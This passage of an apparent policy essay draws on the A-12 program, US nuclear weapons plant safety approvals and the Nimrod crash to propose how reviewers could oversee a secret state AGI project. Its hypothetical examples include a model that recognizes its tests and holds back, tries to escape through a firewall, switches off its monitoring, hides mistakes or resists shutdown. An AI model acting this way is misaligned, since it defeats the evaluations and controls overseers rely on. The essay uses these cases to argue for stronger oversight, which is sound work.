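Accounts differ on what Cheney knew. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the Navy's investigators concluded that the $1 billion estimate never reached him during the review. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that officials had mentioned it at a briefing he attended on April 5, but without special emphasis. Both could be roughly right, since he could easily have missed a figure mentioned once in passing.

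### What secrecy caused and what managers withheld

The Navy's own inquiry, led by its lawyer Chester Paul Beach, put most of the blame on people who had full access. According to the inspector general's summary of the Beach report, the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly.

A Navy cost analyst had warned in July 1989 that the contract might run $200 million over its ceiling. The program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, used a lower estimate in his reports to superiors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). On May 4, 1990, the companies told him they would very likely exceed the ceiling. Elberfeld wanted to brief Gerald Cann, the Navy's head of acquisition, but Rear Admiral John Calvert did not want to bring Cann a problem without a solution. Elberfeld's briefing shrank to two pages and then to one, and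 then Calvert told him not to bring it. The meeting with Cann was about buying the first six aircraft, a decision for which he needed that evidence.

Government auditors and contracting officers at the companies' plants also had access. They failed to carry out required checks, and the government overpaid the companies by $227 million before it recovered the money.

| What happened | Main cause |
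|---|---|
| Christle's office saw no A-12 reports until March 1990 | Secrecy |
| Officials discounted Christle's estimate because he was new to the data | Secrecy and poor judgment |
| General Dynamics lost a set of government analysts' notes | Security rules |
| The Pentagon comptroller's forecast of a $500 million overrun went nowhere | Betti and the Navy secretary disagreed with it |
| Elberfeld reported a lower figure than his analyst's | Withholding |
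| Calvert kept the companies' warning from Cann | Withholding |

The lost notes belonged to a team of Pentagon cost analysts who visited General Dynamics in January 1990. The program's security rules required them to leave their notes with the company, which would check them for secrets before sending them on. The company lost one set, then decided that those notes had contained nothing classified. The inspector general objected to any procedure that gives a contractor control over the work of the officials overseeing that contractor. A state AGI project would face the same problem if contractors held the models and ran the buildings where reviewers worked.

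Secrecy may have delayed the Pentagon's warning by about eight months, from July 1989, when the Navy's analyst saw trouble in the data, to March 1990, when Christle did. It is hard to know whether an earlier warning from Christle would have changed anything, because the comptroller's staff gave one in October 1989 and their superiors rejected it. Secrecy also made it easier to withhold information. If Christle had been reading the same reports all along, Elberfeld would have taken a much bigger risk by sending his superiors a lower number. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that officials passed on A-12 information orally instead of in writing, which left fewer records to check.

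### Who can see a secret program today

Officials still control access one program at a time. According to Air Force guidance quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, members of Congress's defense committees can see all the Pentagon's special access programs except a few "waived" ones. The Pentagon decides whether other members get access, after consulting the committees' leaders. Aftergood (2011) reported that Air Force employees and contractors could not brief anyone in Congress on such a program without permission from a central Pentagon office. An engineer who wanted to tell Congress about a safety concern would therefore need permission from the department whose program raised the concern.

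10 U.S.C. 119, *Special access programs*, requires the secretary of defense to report to the defense committees by March 1 each year. The report gives the total budget request and, for each program, a brief description, the main milestones and the yearly cost. Congress could not learn from these items whether an AI model was safe. A project could report that it had trained its latest model on time and within budget while its testers were still investigating an escape attempt.

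Congress hears less about waived programs. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*, the agency that runs the nuclear weapons plants can use a waiver, case by case, to leave details out of its report. It must still give those details, with its reasons, to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. These are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers, so eight people would know. They would have to judge a technical argument about an AI model with very few people to consult.

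The same law bars the agency from starting a special access program until 30 days after it notifies the committees. The wait applies only when a program starts, so an AGI project could give notice once and then train five generations of models without another wait.

What Congress learns also depends on which part of the government runs the project. Intelligence agencies must brief Congress on their most restricted programs at least twice a year, under the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*. For parts of the government that the other reporting laws don't cover, the Code forbids spending on a secret program until the head of the organization has briefed congressional leaders. Another section bars the secretary of defense and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting off access to classified programs that the defense committees already had, but it doesn't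 require anyone to show the committees a safety case.

Inspectors general and auditors work inside special access programs. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *External Peer Review of Air Force Audit Agency Special Access Program Projects* (2024) examined the work of auditors cleared for them. But auditors can have access when the managers who plan their work do not. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2017) recommended giving some managers at the contract audit agency access so that they could plan and oversee audits.

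Auditors also need to know that a program exists before they can ask to see it. GAO's *Special Access Programs* found that the Air Force and Navy did not routinely tell the Pentagon's security overseer when they created or ended such a program. Even when an inspector reviews a program, the public may not learn the findings. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that when the inspector general evaluated the secrecy around the B-21 bomber, a spokesman gave no details because the evaluation was classified.

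### The evidence for an AI safety case

Suppose a state AGI project keeps its strongest model on an isolated network and wants to give it a new software tool for research. The safety case is that the model cannot get off the network. If the project is compartmentalized like a weapons program, no single group will hold all the evidence.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Who might lack it | What they could miss |
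|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Testing team | Board members who get only a summary | Failed tests that the summary leaves out |
| Training methods | Contractor's researchers | Testing team | That the model practiced on similar tests |
| Incident logs | Security staff | Outside evaluators | Escape attempts that a safeguard blocked |
| Access to the model itself | Staff who run the computers | Inspectors general and congressional committees | That the version in use is not the version tested |

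Each group could do its own job honestly and still approve something dangerous:

1. The testers run the model 300 times without the new tool, and it never escapes.
2. The researchers know that during training the model learned to recognize practice networks like the testers', so it may have been holding back.
3. The security staff know that last month it tried to reach an outside computer and a firewall blocked it.
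4. The computer staff know that the new tool can change firewall settings.

A reviewer who saw only the test results would have good reason to approve the tool, and would miss that the project was about to give a means of escape to a model that had already tried to get out. At Oak Ridge, too, the danger became clear only when somebody combined facts from two places.

A reviewer with partial access can miss a larger share of hazards than the share of compartments they can't see. If a project has six compartments and a hazard is visible only to someone who sees a particular two of them, it could lie in any of 15 pairs. A reviewer cleared for three compartments can check three pairs, or 20 percent, and one cleared for five can check ten, or 67 percent. Only someone cleared for all six can check every pair.

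Reviewers also need early access. Christle needed only a day or two because the cost reports followed a standard format and he could compare them with records of earlier aircraft. Reviewers of a new AI model would have no such records and might need weeks to understand how the builders had trained and tested it. If the reviewers first saw the evidence just before the decision, the builders could dismiss them as newcomers, as Betti did with Christle.

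### Ways to let reviewers in

A government could give a group of reviewers permanent security clearances, give them a legal right to see evidence, write safety summaries at a lower classification, or have a separate team repeat the tests. These remedies would not have worked equally well at Oak Ridge and in the A-12 program.

| Remedy | At Oak Ridge | In the A-12 program | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
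| Permanently cleared reviewers | A physicist could have inspected the storage from the start | Christle would have known the program before the review | They may grow too close to the builders |
| Access by right | Segrè would not have had to argue his way in | Christle's office could have demanded the reports | Reviewers must know what to ask for |
| Summaries at lower classification | Workers could have learned how to store uranium safely | Little help, because managers would have written them | The writer can leave out bad news |
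| Separate teams repeating the tests | A second team could have checked the Army's 20-kilogram figure | Christle's own analysis found the overrun | They take time and computation |

Permanent clearance solves the problem of reviewers arriving late, because they would be cleared for every compartment before the first training run and would follow the work as it happened. The project's managers should not be able to revoke these clearances, or a reviewer who asked awkward questions could lose access just before a vote. Fixed terms would reduce the risk that reviewers came to think like the builders, but each replacement would need time to learn the program.

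Christle got access only after a senior official arranged it for the aircraft review. One of his analysts was approved on the day the office got access, so a long background check was not the obstacle in this case. If he had had a right to access, he would not have needed the official's help. Congress could give an AGI board the same kind of right that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has. The project would also have to give the board a complete list of its compartments, tests and incidents, because the board can't ask for documents it doesn't know exist. The board, not a contractor, would keep the reviewers' notes.

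Lower-classification summaries are best for the people who work with a dangerous system, but they are a poor basis for a sign-off. At Oak Ridge, a lesson on how neutrons behave was enough for the engineers to begin redesigning the plant. An AGI project could likewise tell its computer staff that a model had tried to switch off its monitoring, without telling them how the researchers had trained it.

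Separate testing gives the board evidence that the builders did not produce. It works best if the second team uses a different method, as Christle did when he compared the A-12 with other aircraft. If a second AI team only reran the builders' tests, a model that had learned to recognize those tests would fool both teams. So the second team would need to write its own tests and run them on the actual model, inside the project's secure buildings.

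Permanent clearance and access by right matter most, because without them nobody outside the builders' team can check a summary or arrange a second test. Even together, the four remedies would not have been enough in the A-12 program, where people with access produced correct warnings and their superiors ignored them. The inspector general criticized Betti for accepting the companies' assurances without making them or the Navy show what was wrong with Christle's figures. When reviewers and builders disagree, an AGI project could require the builders to answer in writing and the board to read both sides before it votes. The inspector general thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to settle the A-12 dispute in the few days before Cheney's briefing, but was troubled that nobody seriously tried during the next three weeks. A board might therefore need to delay its vote by a few weeks when a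 serious disagreement appears late.

### The security argument against wider access

Every additional person who knows a secret might reveal it, and these reviewers would know more than almost anyone else in the project. During the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Keeping Oak Ridge's workers ignorant did not stop him, but tighter compartments inside Los Alamos might have limited what he could give away.

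Suppose an AGI project has 500 staff, each of whom knows one of its six compartments and has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking everything they know. Their leaks would expose an average of half a compartment a year. If 20 reviewers know all six compartments and are equally likely to leak, they would expose another 0.12 of a compartment a year. Adding the reviewers would therefore increase headcount by 4 percent and expected exposure by 24 percent.

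That is a good reason to have few reviewers, but not to have none. With five reviewers instead of 20, expected exposure rises by only 6 percent. The project can reduce the risk further by having reviewers read documents only in secure rooms and run tests only on its own computers. They would never need a copy of the model's weights, which a rival would most like to steal. Some risk would remain because they would need to know something about the training methods, which are also valuable.

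Secrecy can also slow the work. At Los Alamos, Feynman took over a group of young Army engineers who ran calculations on IBM machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them the purpose, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. The group also had a new supervisor and had learned to run several problems at once, so the gain did not come from the explanation alone. But Feynman says the engineers began inventing better methods once they understood the work. Staff who understand a hazard may likewise find safeguards their managers had not thought of.

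Some requests for access will still be hard to judge, such as one for the full details of a new training method. A senior security official outside the project could decide these within a few days. The project's managers should not decide them, because a refusal could protect the managers as well as the secret. If the official refused, the project could not pass the gate until the builders proved the claim to the board another way.

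## Safety approval and outside review in US nuclear weapons plants

The Energy Department already requires signed safety cases inside a secret program. Its contractors make plutonium parts at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and assemble and dismantle warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas. They may not do hazardous nuclear work until the department has approved a written analysis of what could go wrong. A separate agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), has experts with security clearances and a legal right to see the evidence, a right Christle lacked in the A-12 program. But the Board can only advise, and since late 2025 the department has been cutting off its access.

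### How a plant gets approval

The department's nuclear safety regulation, 10 CFR 830, covers all but its least hazardous nuclear facilities. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Statement of Safety Basis Policy* requires the contractor to analyze the facility, the work and the hazards, and to identify the limits and safeguards that protect workers and the public. The contractor records this in a documented safety analysis. For a plutonium workshop, the analysis would cover accidents such as a fire or an earthquake, estimate how much plutonium would escape, and name the equipment that has to work. It is also the basis for operating limits, such as the most plutonium a room may hold.

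The department reviews the analysis and approves it if satisfied. The contractor must then work within the approved limits and keep the analysis current. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), contractors had to submit each year either an updated analysis for approval or a letter confirming that nothing had changed. They also had to adopt any safeguard the department ordered.

The contractor writes the safety case and the Department of Energy approves it, but the department also wants the weapons produced. Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, quotes the law's description of the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of these facilities.

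### When a change needs new approval

Contractors constantly replace equipment and rewrite procedures, and the department could not review every change. They use the "unreviewed safety question" test to decide which changes need approval. Staff compare the change with the approved analysis and ask:

1. Could it make an accident in the analysis more likely, or worse?
2. Could it cause a kind of accident the analysis does not cover?
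3. Does it show that the analysis may be inadequate?

If any answer is yes, the contractor needs the department's approval before acting, according to the Department of Energy's *Unreviewed Safety Question Process*; otherwise it can go ahead. For example, if a workshop replaces a storage cabinet with one that resists fire equally well and holds the same amount of plutonium, all the answers are no. If the new cabinet holds twice as much, a fire could release more, so the department has to approve the replacement. The answers depend on what *could* happen, so nobody has to prove that an accident is likely.

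The contractor applies the test itself, under a procedure the department has approved. This is a weakness because a contractor behind schedule has a reason to answer no. In 2020 the department revised the process, partly to make operations more efficient (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Safety Management*, 2020). The same year, the Board made a formal recommendation on the department's nuclear safety requirements. Six years later, the department had not completed the steps it had promised in response.

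The Code of Federal Regulations' *Unreviewed safety question process* requires a contractor that learns its safety analysis may be inadequate to immediately put the facility in a safe condition, notify the Department of Energy and apply the unreviewed safety question test. The contractor must also send the department a safety evaluation before lifting any restrictions.

### The same test for a modified AI model

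A state AGI project could use a similar test to decide which changes to an approved model need a new safety case.

| Question about the change | Example that would need new approval |
|---|---|
| Could known misbehavior become more likely? | Running ten times as many copies of the model |
| Could it do more harm? | Letting the model edit the software that other teams rely on |
| Could a new kind of harm occur? | Connecting the model to laboratory equipment |
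| May the safety case be inadequate? | Discovering that the model recognizes its tests |

In the last example, nobody has changed the model, but staff have learned that some of their evidence is unreliable. Under the nuclear rule, they would restrict the model's access before working out how much of the safety case still holds.

Each new version has to be compared with the model the board approved, because small changes add up. Suppose a project needs approval whenever effective compute doubles, and its staff make a series of updates that each add 20 percent. If they compare each version with the one before, no update will need approval. If they compare each version with the approved one, the fourth update will need approval, because it brings the total increase to 107 percent. The nuclear test avoids this problem by comparing every change with the approved analysis.

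Further training is harder to fit into the test. An engineer can usually trace what a new cabinet will affect, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers. Any further training could therefore create a new kind of harm, so strictly speaking every update would need approval, which means 52 approvals a year for a project that updated its model weekly. The board could instead approve a range in advance, such as up to 50 percent more effective compute with no new tools, and require staff to stop if the model showed an ability not predicted in the safety case.

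### The 25 rem guideline

The department's numerical standard for accidents that could harm the public is 25 rem. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how much damage different kinds of radiation do to the body. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year, so 25 rem is roughly 40 years' worth. That dose would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer by one or two percentage points.

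Analysts first calculate the radiation dose from an accident to an imaginary person at the site boundary, assuming that no safety equipment works. If the dose is close to 25 rem or higher, the plant needs equipment of the highest safety grade to prevent the accident or reduce the dose. They then repeat the calculation with the equipment working.

The dose depends on how much plutonium escapes in a form people can inhale, which analysts estimate by multiplying five factors:

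escaped plutonium = material at risk × share damaged × share that becomes airborne × share small enough to inhale × share that leaks from the building

Suppose a workshop holds 1,000 kilograms of plutonium and a fire damages half of it. If 0.1 percent of the damaged material becomes airborne, half of that is small enough to inhale, and 40 percent of the inhalable material leaks out, 100 grams escape. Suppose also that 100 grams would give the person at the boundary a dose of 20 rem, which is below the guideline. If the airborne, inhalable and leaked fractions are each really twice as large, 800 grams escape and the dose is 160 rem, more than six times the guideline.

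The department can still approve the analysis of a plant that exceeds 25 rem if the contractor explains why work should continue and how it will reduce the risk. The guideline therefore requires the contractor to justify the work and look for improvements, but it is not a strict limit.

### Earthquake and fire at PF-4

Plutonium Facility 4 (PF-4) at Los Alamos has been a severe test of the guideline. The building is almost 50 years old, stands on a fault system and is the only US plant now handling plutonium for weapons. Its most serious hypothetical accident is an earthquake that knocks over glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and starts a fire.

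In October 2009 the Board warned the energy secretary about the analysis the department had approved the year before. Even with the safety systems the analysis relied on, the calculated dose at the boundary was over 2,500 rem, more than 100 times the guideline. Plutonium stays in the body, so the calculation adds up the dose over 50 years. PF-4 kept operating while the laboratory removed material that could burn, moved plutonium into stronger containers and reinforced the building. In 2011 a revised analysis put the dose just below 25 rem, but the Board objected that some of its assumptions were too optimistic.

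A new study shows how much the disputed factors in the calculation matter. In the department's 2008 scenario, just over one kilogram of plutonium escaped and caused an average of nine cancer deaths, according to KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026). Researchers led by Sébastien Philippe of the University of Wisconsin-Madison got a similar average with the government's method, then changed the assumptions. The government had used data from the 1960s through the 1980s. Later soil studies at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant near Denver that had hundreds of fires, found particles about one-fifth the size the government assumed. Smaller particles travel farther and stay in the lungs longer.

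Philippe's team modeled 8,760 releases, one for each hour of 2022. With the smaller particles, a release on one October night could eventually have killed up to 210 people. If just over five kilograms had escaped, which the team also considered possible based on the Rocky Flats data, about 1,000 people could have died. Philippe says the consequences could be 10 to 100 times worse than the government's estimates, though both sides used the same basic physics. Part of that gap comes from comparing bad nights with an average. Steven Hanna, an outside expert, also said the team could have accounted more fully for statistical uncertainty.

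For decades the Board had recommended a ventilation system that would still trap plutonium particles after a disaster, which would reduce the last factor in the calculation. In 2022 the department said the system was too expensive. The Board could only advise, so the department was free to refuse, and PF-4 kept its approval. The chance of a major release is very small, so the department may have been right that the money would do more good elsewhere. But the agency that made that judgment also had to pay for the upgrade and needed the plant's output.

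### The halt of 2013

PF-4's longest stoppage was over a different hazard, an accidental chain reaction like the one feared at Oak Ridge. *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (Malone, 2017) describes how technicians lined up eight plutonium rods on a table to photograph them in August 2011. A few more rods nearby could have set off a reaction, which shows that an approved safety analysis protects staff only if they follow its limits.

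In June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, halted most of PF-4's work with plutonium because of continuing problems with criticality safety, the prevention of accidental chain reactions. McMillan worked for the contractor that ran the laboratory, and neither the Board nor the department ordered the halt. His decision is good evidence that a builder will sometimes stop its own work even when it loses a lot by doing so. But the halt came almost two years after the photograph, and the approval process had not forced him to order it.

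The laboratory restarted operations in stages, beginning with simpler work, while some of the riskiest operations stayed shut for three years or more. Staff had to re-examine the procedures and criticality limits for each operation, and riskier operations also had to pass formal readiness reviews before they could resume. A state AGI project could reopen in the same way after a pause, starting with its least capable models and requiring separate approval for each tool or permission it restored.

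### A board that can inspect but not compel

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after revelations of unsafe work at the weapons plants. The Board is independent of the Department of Energy, and its staff can inspect facilities, question contractors and read classified documents. Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which the energy secretary must answer but may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and give an AGI board the power to refuse approval.

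The law excludes the safety of nuclear weapons themselves from the Board's work, although it entitles the Board to any information about weapons that it needs. The Board can therefore examine how workers at Pantex take a warhead apart, but it does not oversee the warhead's design. This exclusion makes sense for nuclear weapons because factory accidents and design flaws are largely separate problems. A similar exclusion would severely weaken an AGI board, because the model is both the product and the main hazard, and a project could keep almost everything important out of the board's review by calling it a question of model design.

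In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily. The order let the department decide what the Board needed to see and withhold draft documents. Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 by narrowing the secretary's grounds for refusing access and confirming the Board's right to see internal deliberations. GAO later concluded that, in the order, the department had wrongly claimed the power to decide what access the Board should have. The department replaced the order, and in 2022 it signed an agreement with the Board on how to work together.

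The same act also barred Board members from staying past the end of their terms in most cases (GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025)), which made vacancies more likely. The Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It fell to two when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers left that October at the end of his term, leaving Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, as the only member (Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025)). Without the 2020 restriction Summers might have stayed, but the Board would still have lacked a quorum.

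The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that after a year without a quorum the Board would essentially be able to offer only nonbinding advice. The secretary has to answer the Board's formal recommendations but not advice of this kind. The president can therefore take away the Board's strongest tool, the formal recommendation, by not nominating anyone. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) still listed the missing nominations among the threats to the Board's work.

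### The access dispute of 2026

On March 10, 2026, Sosson and another senior department official sent new instructions to the managers of the weapons sites. They described the Board as an advisory body with no power to enforce rules, and told staff not to give it draft safety standards. Employees who thought a request might be outside the Board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters.

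In a letter of April 29, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied that this repeated much of what Congress had rejected after 2018. By law, the secretary must provide whatever access "the Board considers necessary". He can deny access to anyone who lacks a clearance or does not need the information for their duties, but he cannot overrule the Board on what its work requires. Some career officials had also said that the department had not answered certain requests because the Board lacked a quorum. The Board replied that its right to information did not depend on how many members it had.

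The department has serious reasons to want some privacy. Officials may speak less frankly about a draft rule if outsiders are reading it, but the 2020 act addressed this by letting the Board see deliberations while forbidding it to publish them. Some of the Nevada site's work is also outside the Board's jurisdiction. That would justify withholding documents about that work, but it is a poor reason to let the department alone decide which documents those are.

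In its July report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) called its access problems the most significant in its history. It listed eight outright denials in the first half of the year and nine overdue requests. Some concerned routine information, such as weekly reports and meetings that the Board's staff had long been able to follow. Others stopped safety reviews. At Pantex, the Board had begun reviewing electrical testers that help keep stray current out of nuclear explosives. On March 11 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons plants, suspended its cooperation to consider whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction, and it had given no answer by July.

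NNSA also approved permanent exemptions from the safety-analysis requirements of 10 CFR 830 for two projects at Pantex. The Board asked for the technical reviews behind these exemptions, but NNSA refused because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". As a result, nobody outside the department could check whether the reviews were sound. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in November that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

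The regulation itself has survived the administration's deregulation drive. In May 2026 the Department of Energy added expiration dates to several of its rules but not to 10 CFR 830. The department explained in *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) that the rule supports the federal system of financial protection for nuclear accidents. Contractors therefore have a financial reason to want the rule kept.

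The department has been less careful with requirements that are easier to change. It cut more than 750 pages of safety and security orders for new experimental reactors and shared the new versions with companies but not the public, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The instructions for a team set up in 2025 to improve plutonium core production at the weapons plants included reducing safety-analysis requirements. The Board asked for the team's draft plan but had not received it by July. These changes are coming as the plants have to produce more, because Congress wants at least 30 cores a year by 2030.

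A right to see evidence is weak when the reviewer can only advise. If the department withholds a document from the Board, work continues, and the Board's main response is to complain to Congress. If an AGI board had to approve each step, missing evidence would block that step, so the builders would have a reason to provide it quickly.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Engineers have burned plutonium in laboratories, measured the particles and studied what radiation does to people, so they can argue about each factor in a dose calculation and settle some of the disputes by experiment. An analyst of AI risk could multiply similar factors: the number of tasks a model performs, the share in which it tries to do harm, the share of those attempts that get past the safeguards, and the damage each time. Only the first is easy to count. The second is especially hard to measure because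 a model, unlike plutonium, may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

AI also has no good counterpart to the site boundary. Radiation usually weakens with distance, so an analyst can calculate the dose to the person at greatest risk outside the site and compare it with 25 rem. A model that got onto the internet could do as much damage on another continent as next door. Officials also have no agreed unit for adding up a stolen password, a sabotaged experiment and a model that resists being shut down. The worst release in Philippe's study would kill about 1,000 people, whereas some researchers fear that an uncontrolled AGI could kill everyone.

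PF-4 also gives reason not to trust the first risk estimate anyone proposes for AI. Nuclear engineers have had decades of measurements, and their estimates for one building still differ by a factor of 10 or more. If an AGI project reported a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the board should ask how that estimate would change under the least favorable plausible assumptions. If it rose to 1 in 100, the board should not approve the step based on the lower figure.

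The project could still limit things its staff can count, such as computation, copies of a model and the networks each copy can reach. PF-4's staff follow similar limits on kilograms of plutonium and the distance between containers. Those limits come from measured physics, while an AGI board would have to set its limits mostly by judgment. The board should therefore start with low limits and raise them only after the project has worked safely within them.

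## A signed safety case that failed: the Nimrod aircraft

Experts could argue over PF-4's safety analysis for years because they had read it. Britain's Nimrod was a military patrol and reconnaissance aircraft, and the official adviser on its safety case approved the case without reading the reports behind it. On September 2, 2006, about 18 months after the authors finished the case, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

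The defense secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, to investigate. His two-year inquiry led to *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash.

### The fire and its causes

Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, described XV230's last minutes. Within 90 seconds of refueling from a tanker in flight, the crew got almost simultaneous warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in another compartment. They sent a mayday and turned toward Kandahar, but they could not reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage with no automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the first warning, XV230 exploded at about 3,000 feet.

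Fuel had probably overflowed during refueling and reached a hot-air duct. The manufacturers had created the danger in three steps. They fitted the duct around 1969, extended the hot ductwork around 1979 and installed permanent refueling equipment around 1989.

BAE Systems, which took over from those manufacturers, said in response to the review that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). The company had a point, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it, and the coroner disagreed with Haddon-Cave about where the fuel came from. But Haddon-Cave's criticism of the safety case does not depend on which leak fed the fire. He had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel, and British and American accident investigators supported the military inquiry's main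 conclusions.

### Who wrote the case and who accepted it

From September 2002, military regulations required a safety case for each type of aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems wrote the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the aircraft, accepted BAE's work and carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

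When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Some were both, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot duct. For many of the hazards in these two groups, BAE offered only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the impression it had finished the job and deliberately did not tell the ministry how much it had left open.

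The project team could have found this out by reading the reports carefully, but it didn't. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without enough supervision, and had never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit it. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. The project team and QinetiQ then both signed off BAE's work.

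That left the project team to rate the outstanding hazards, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". A fire there could destroy the aircraft, so the rating was justified only if such a fire was extremely unlikely, and nobody had shown that it was. In November 2004, while the team was still working on the case, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

The team's leader, George Baber, later told the coroner's inquest that somebody had made a mistake in the hazard assessment. He said that, with hindsight, the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly. A BBC report of his evidence appears in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe.

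### Why nobody looked harder

Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that Haddon-Cave compared the work to archaeology, because the people preparing the safety case dug up old design documents instead of analyzing the aircraft afresh. An exercise like that can only confirm what people already believe, unless an old document happens to mention the danger.

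A 30-year record without such a fire is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. By the rule for trials without a failure, it would show with 95 percent confidence only that the fleet's yearly chance of a fire of this kind was below about 10 percent. The refueling equipment had been permanent only since about 1989, so only about 15 years of the record applied to fires that started during refueling, which raises the limit to nearly 20 percent. The early years might also have been safer than the later ones, because the aircraft were getting older and flying more missions.

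Pressure to cut costs made it harder to question the assumption. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, says the ministry ordered its logistics organization to cut costs by 20 percent between 2000 and 2006. Managers kept reorganizing to meet that target, and the chapter lists 20 separate programs of change and savings. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 getting ahead meant being "on top of your budget", whereas earlier it had meant being on top of airworthiness.

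The cuts also removed people who might have objected. The ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety. In 1998 a review team set up by that inspectorate had warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the Nimrod's safety, and officials had dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry also removed a tier of senior officers above Baber in the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. He said he felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained Baber's failures but did not think they excused him.

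The ministry had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, but its replacement was late, so the existing fleet had to keep flying over Iraq and Afghanistan. This made the condition of the old aircraft more important.

Haddon-Cave claimed that a proper safety case would have prevented the crash. For that to be true, someone would have had to read that the duct was dangerous, then modify the aircraft or restrict its use while commanders needed it for two wars. A good safety case makes such a decision easier to defend, but someone must still be able and willing to make it.

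### What a signature has to mean

Baber was a named officer with authority over the project, but he was in a poor position to reject BAE's work. Doing so would have taken more time and money while his superiors were asking for savings. In a state AGI project, the person who signs should have enough technical knowledge to question the builders, enough time to study their evidence, and no deadline or savings target that they would miss by refusing.

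A safety case with open hazards is not ready to be signed. Its authors will usually close the easiest hazards first, so closing 60 out of 100 may be less progress than it sounds. If each of the remaining 40 has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, the combined chance is about 4 percent a year.

A ban on open hazards would not have saved XV230, because the project team closed H73 by calling it tolerable, and the case could have met such a rule by March 2005. Somebody outside the team has to check the evidence for each closure. If nobody can close a hazard properly, the sign-off authority can approve a narrower use that avoids it, as the ministry might have done by banning refueling in flight.

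The reviewers also have to be independent of the team whose work they check. QinetiQ was advising its customer, the project team, on a safety case the team wanted to finish, and Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". An AGI board could reduce this pressure by choosing and paying the outside assessors itself. It could also ask them to list every document they had read, so that nobody could sign off on reports they had not read.

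These failures could all recur in an AGI project whose own team writes the safety case and whose leaders accept it.

| On the Nimrod | In an AGI project |
|---|---|
| BAE examined a design it had inherited from its predecessors | The researchers who trained a model judge whether their own methods taught it to deceive |
| BAE left hazards open with a note that they needed more work | The team puts sabotage by the model under "future research", and leaders approve wider use |
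| People took 30 years of flying as proof of safety | Leaders take a year of internal deployment without a known incident as proof |
| The project team put a junior person in charge of the case | The director gives it to a manager too junior to delay a training run |
| QinetiQ signed without reading the reports | An outside assessor signs after a briefing |
| The team's leader had to deliver savings | The director who signs has promised the president a model by a certain date |

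Haddon-Cave also complained that safety-case writers made too little use of the people who operated the equipment. Crews and mechanics can report leaks and odd repairs that never appear in design documents. In an AGI project, researchers who use a model every day may be the first to notice that it hides mistakes or ignores instructions, so the writers should interview them before anyone signs the safety case.

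### What Britain changed

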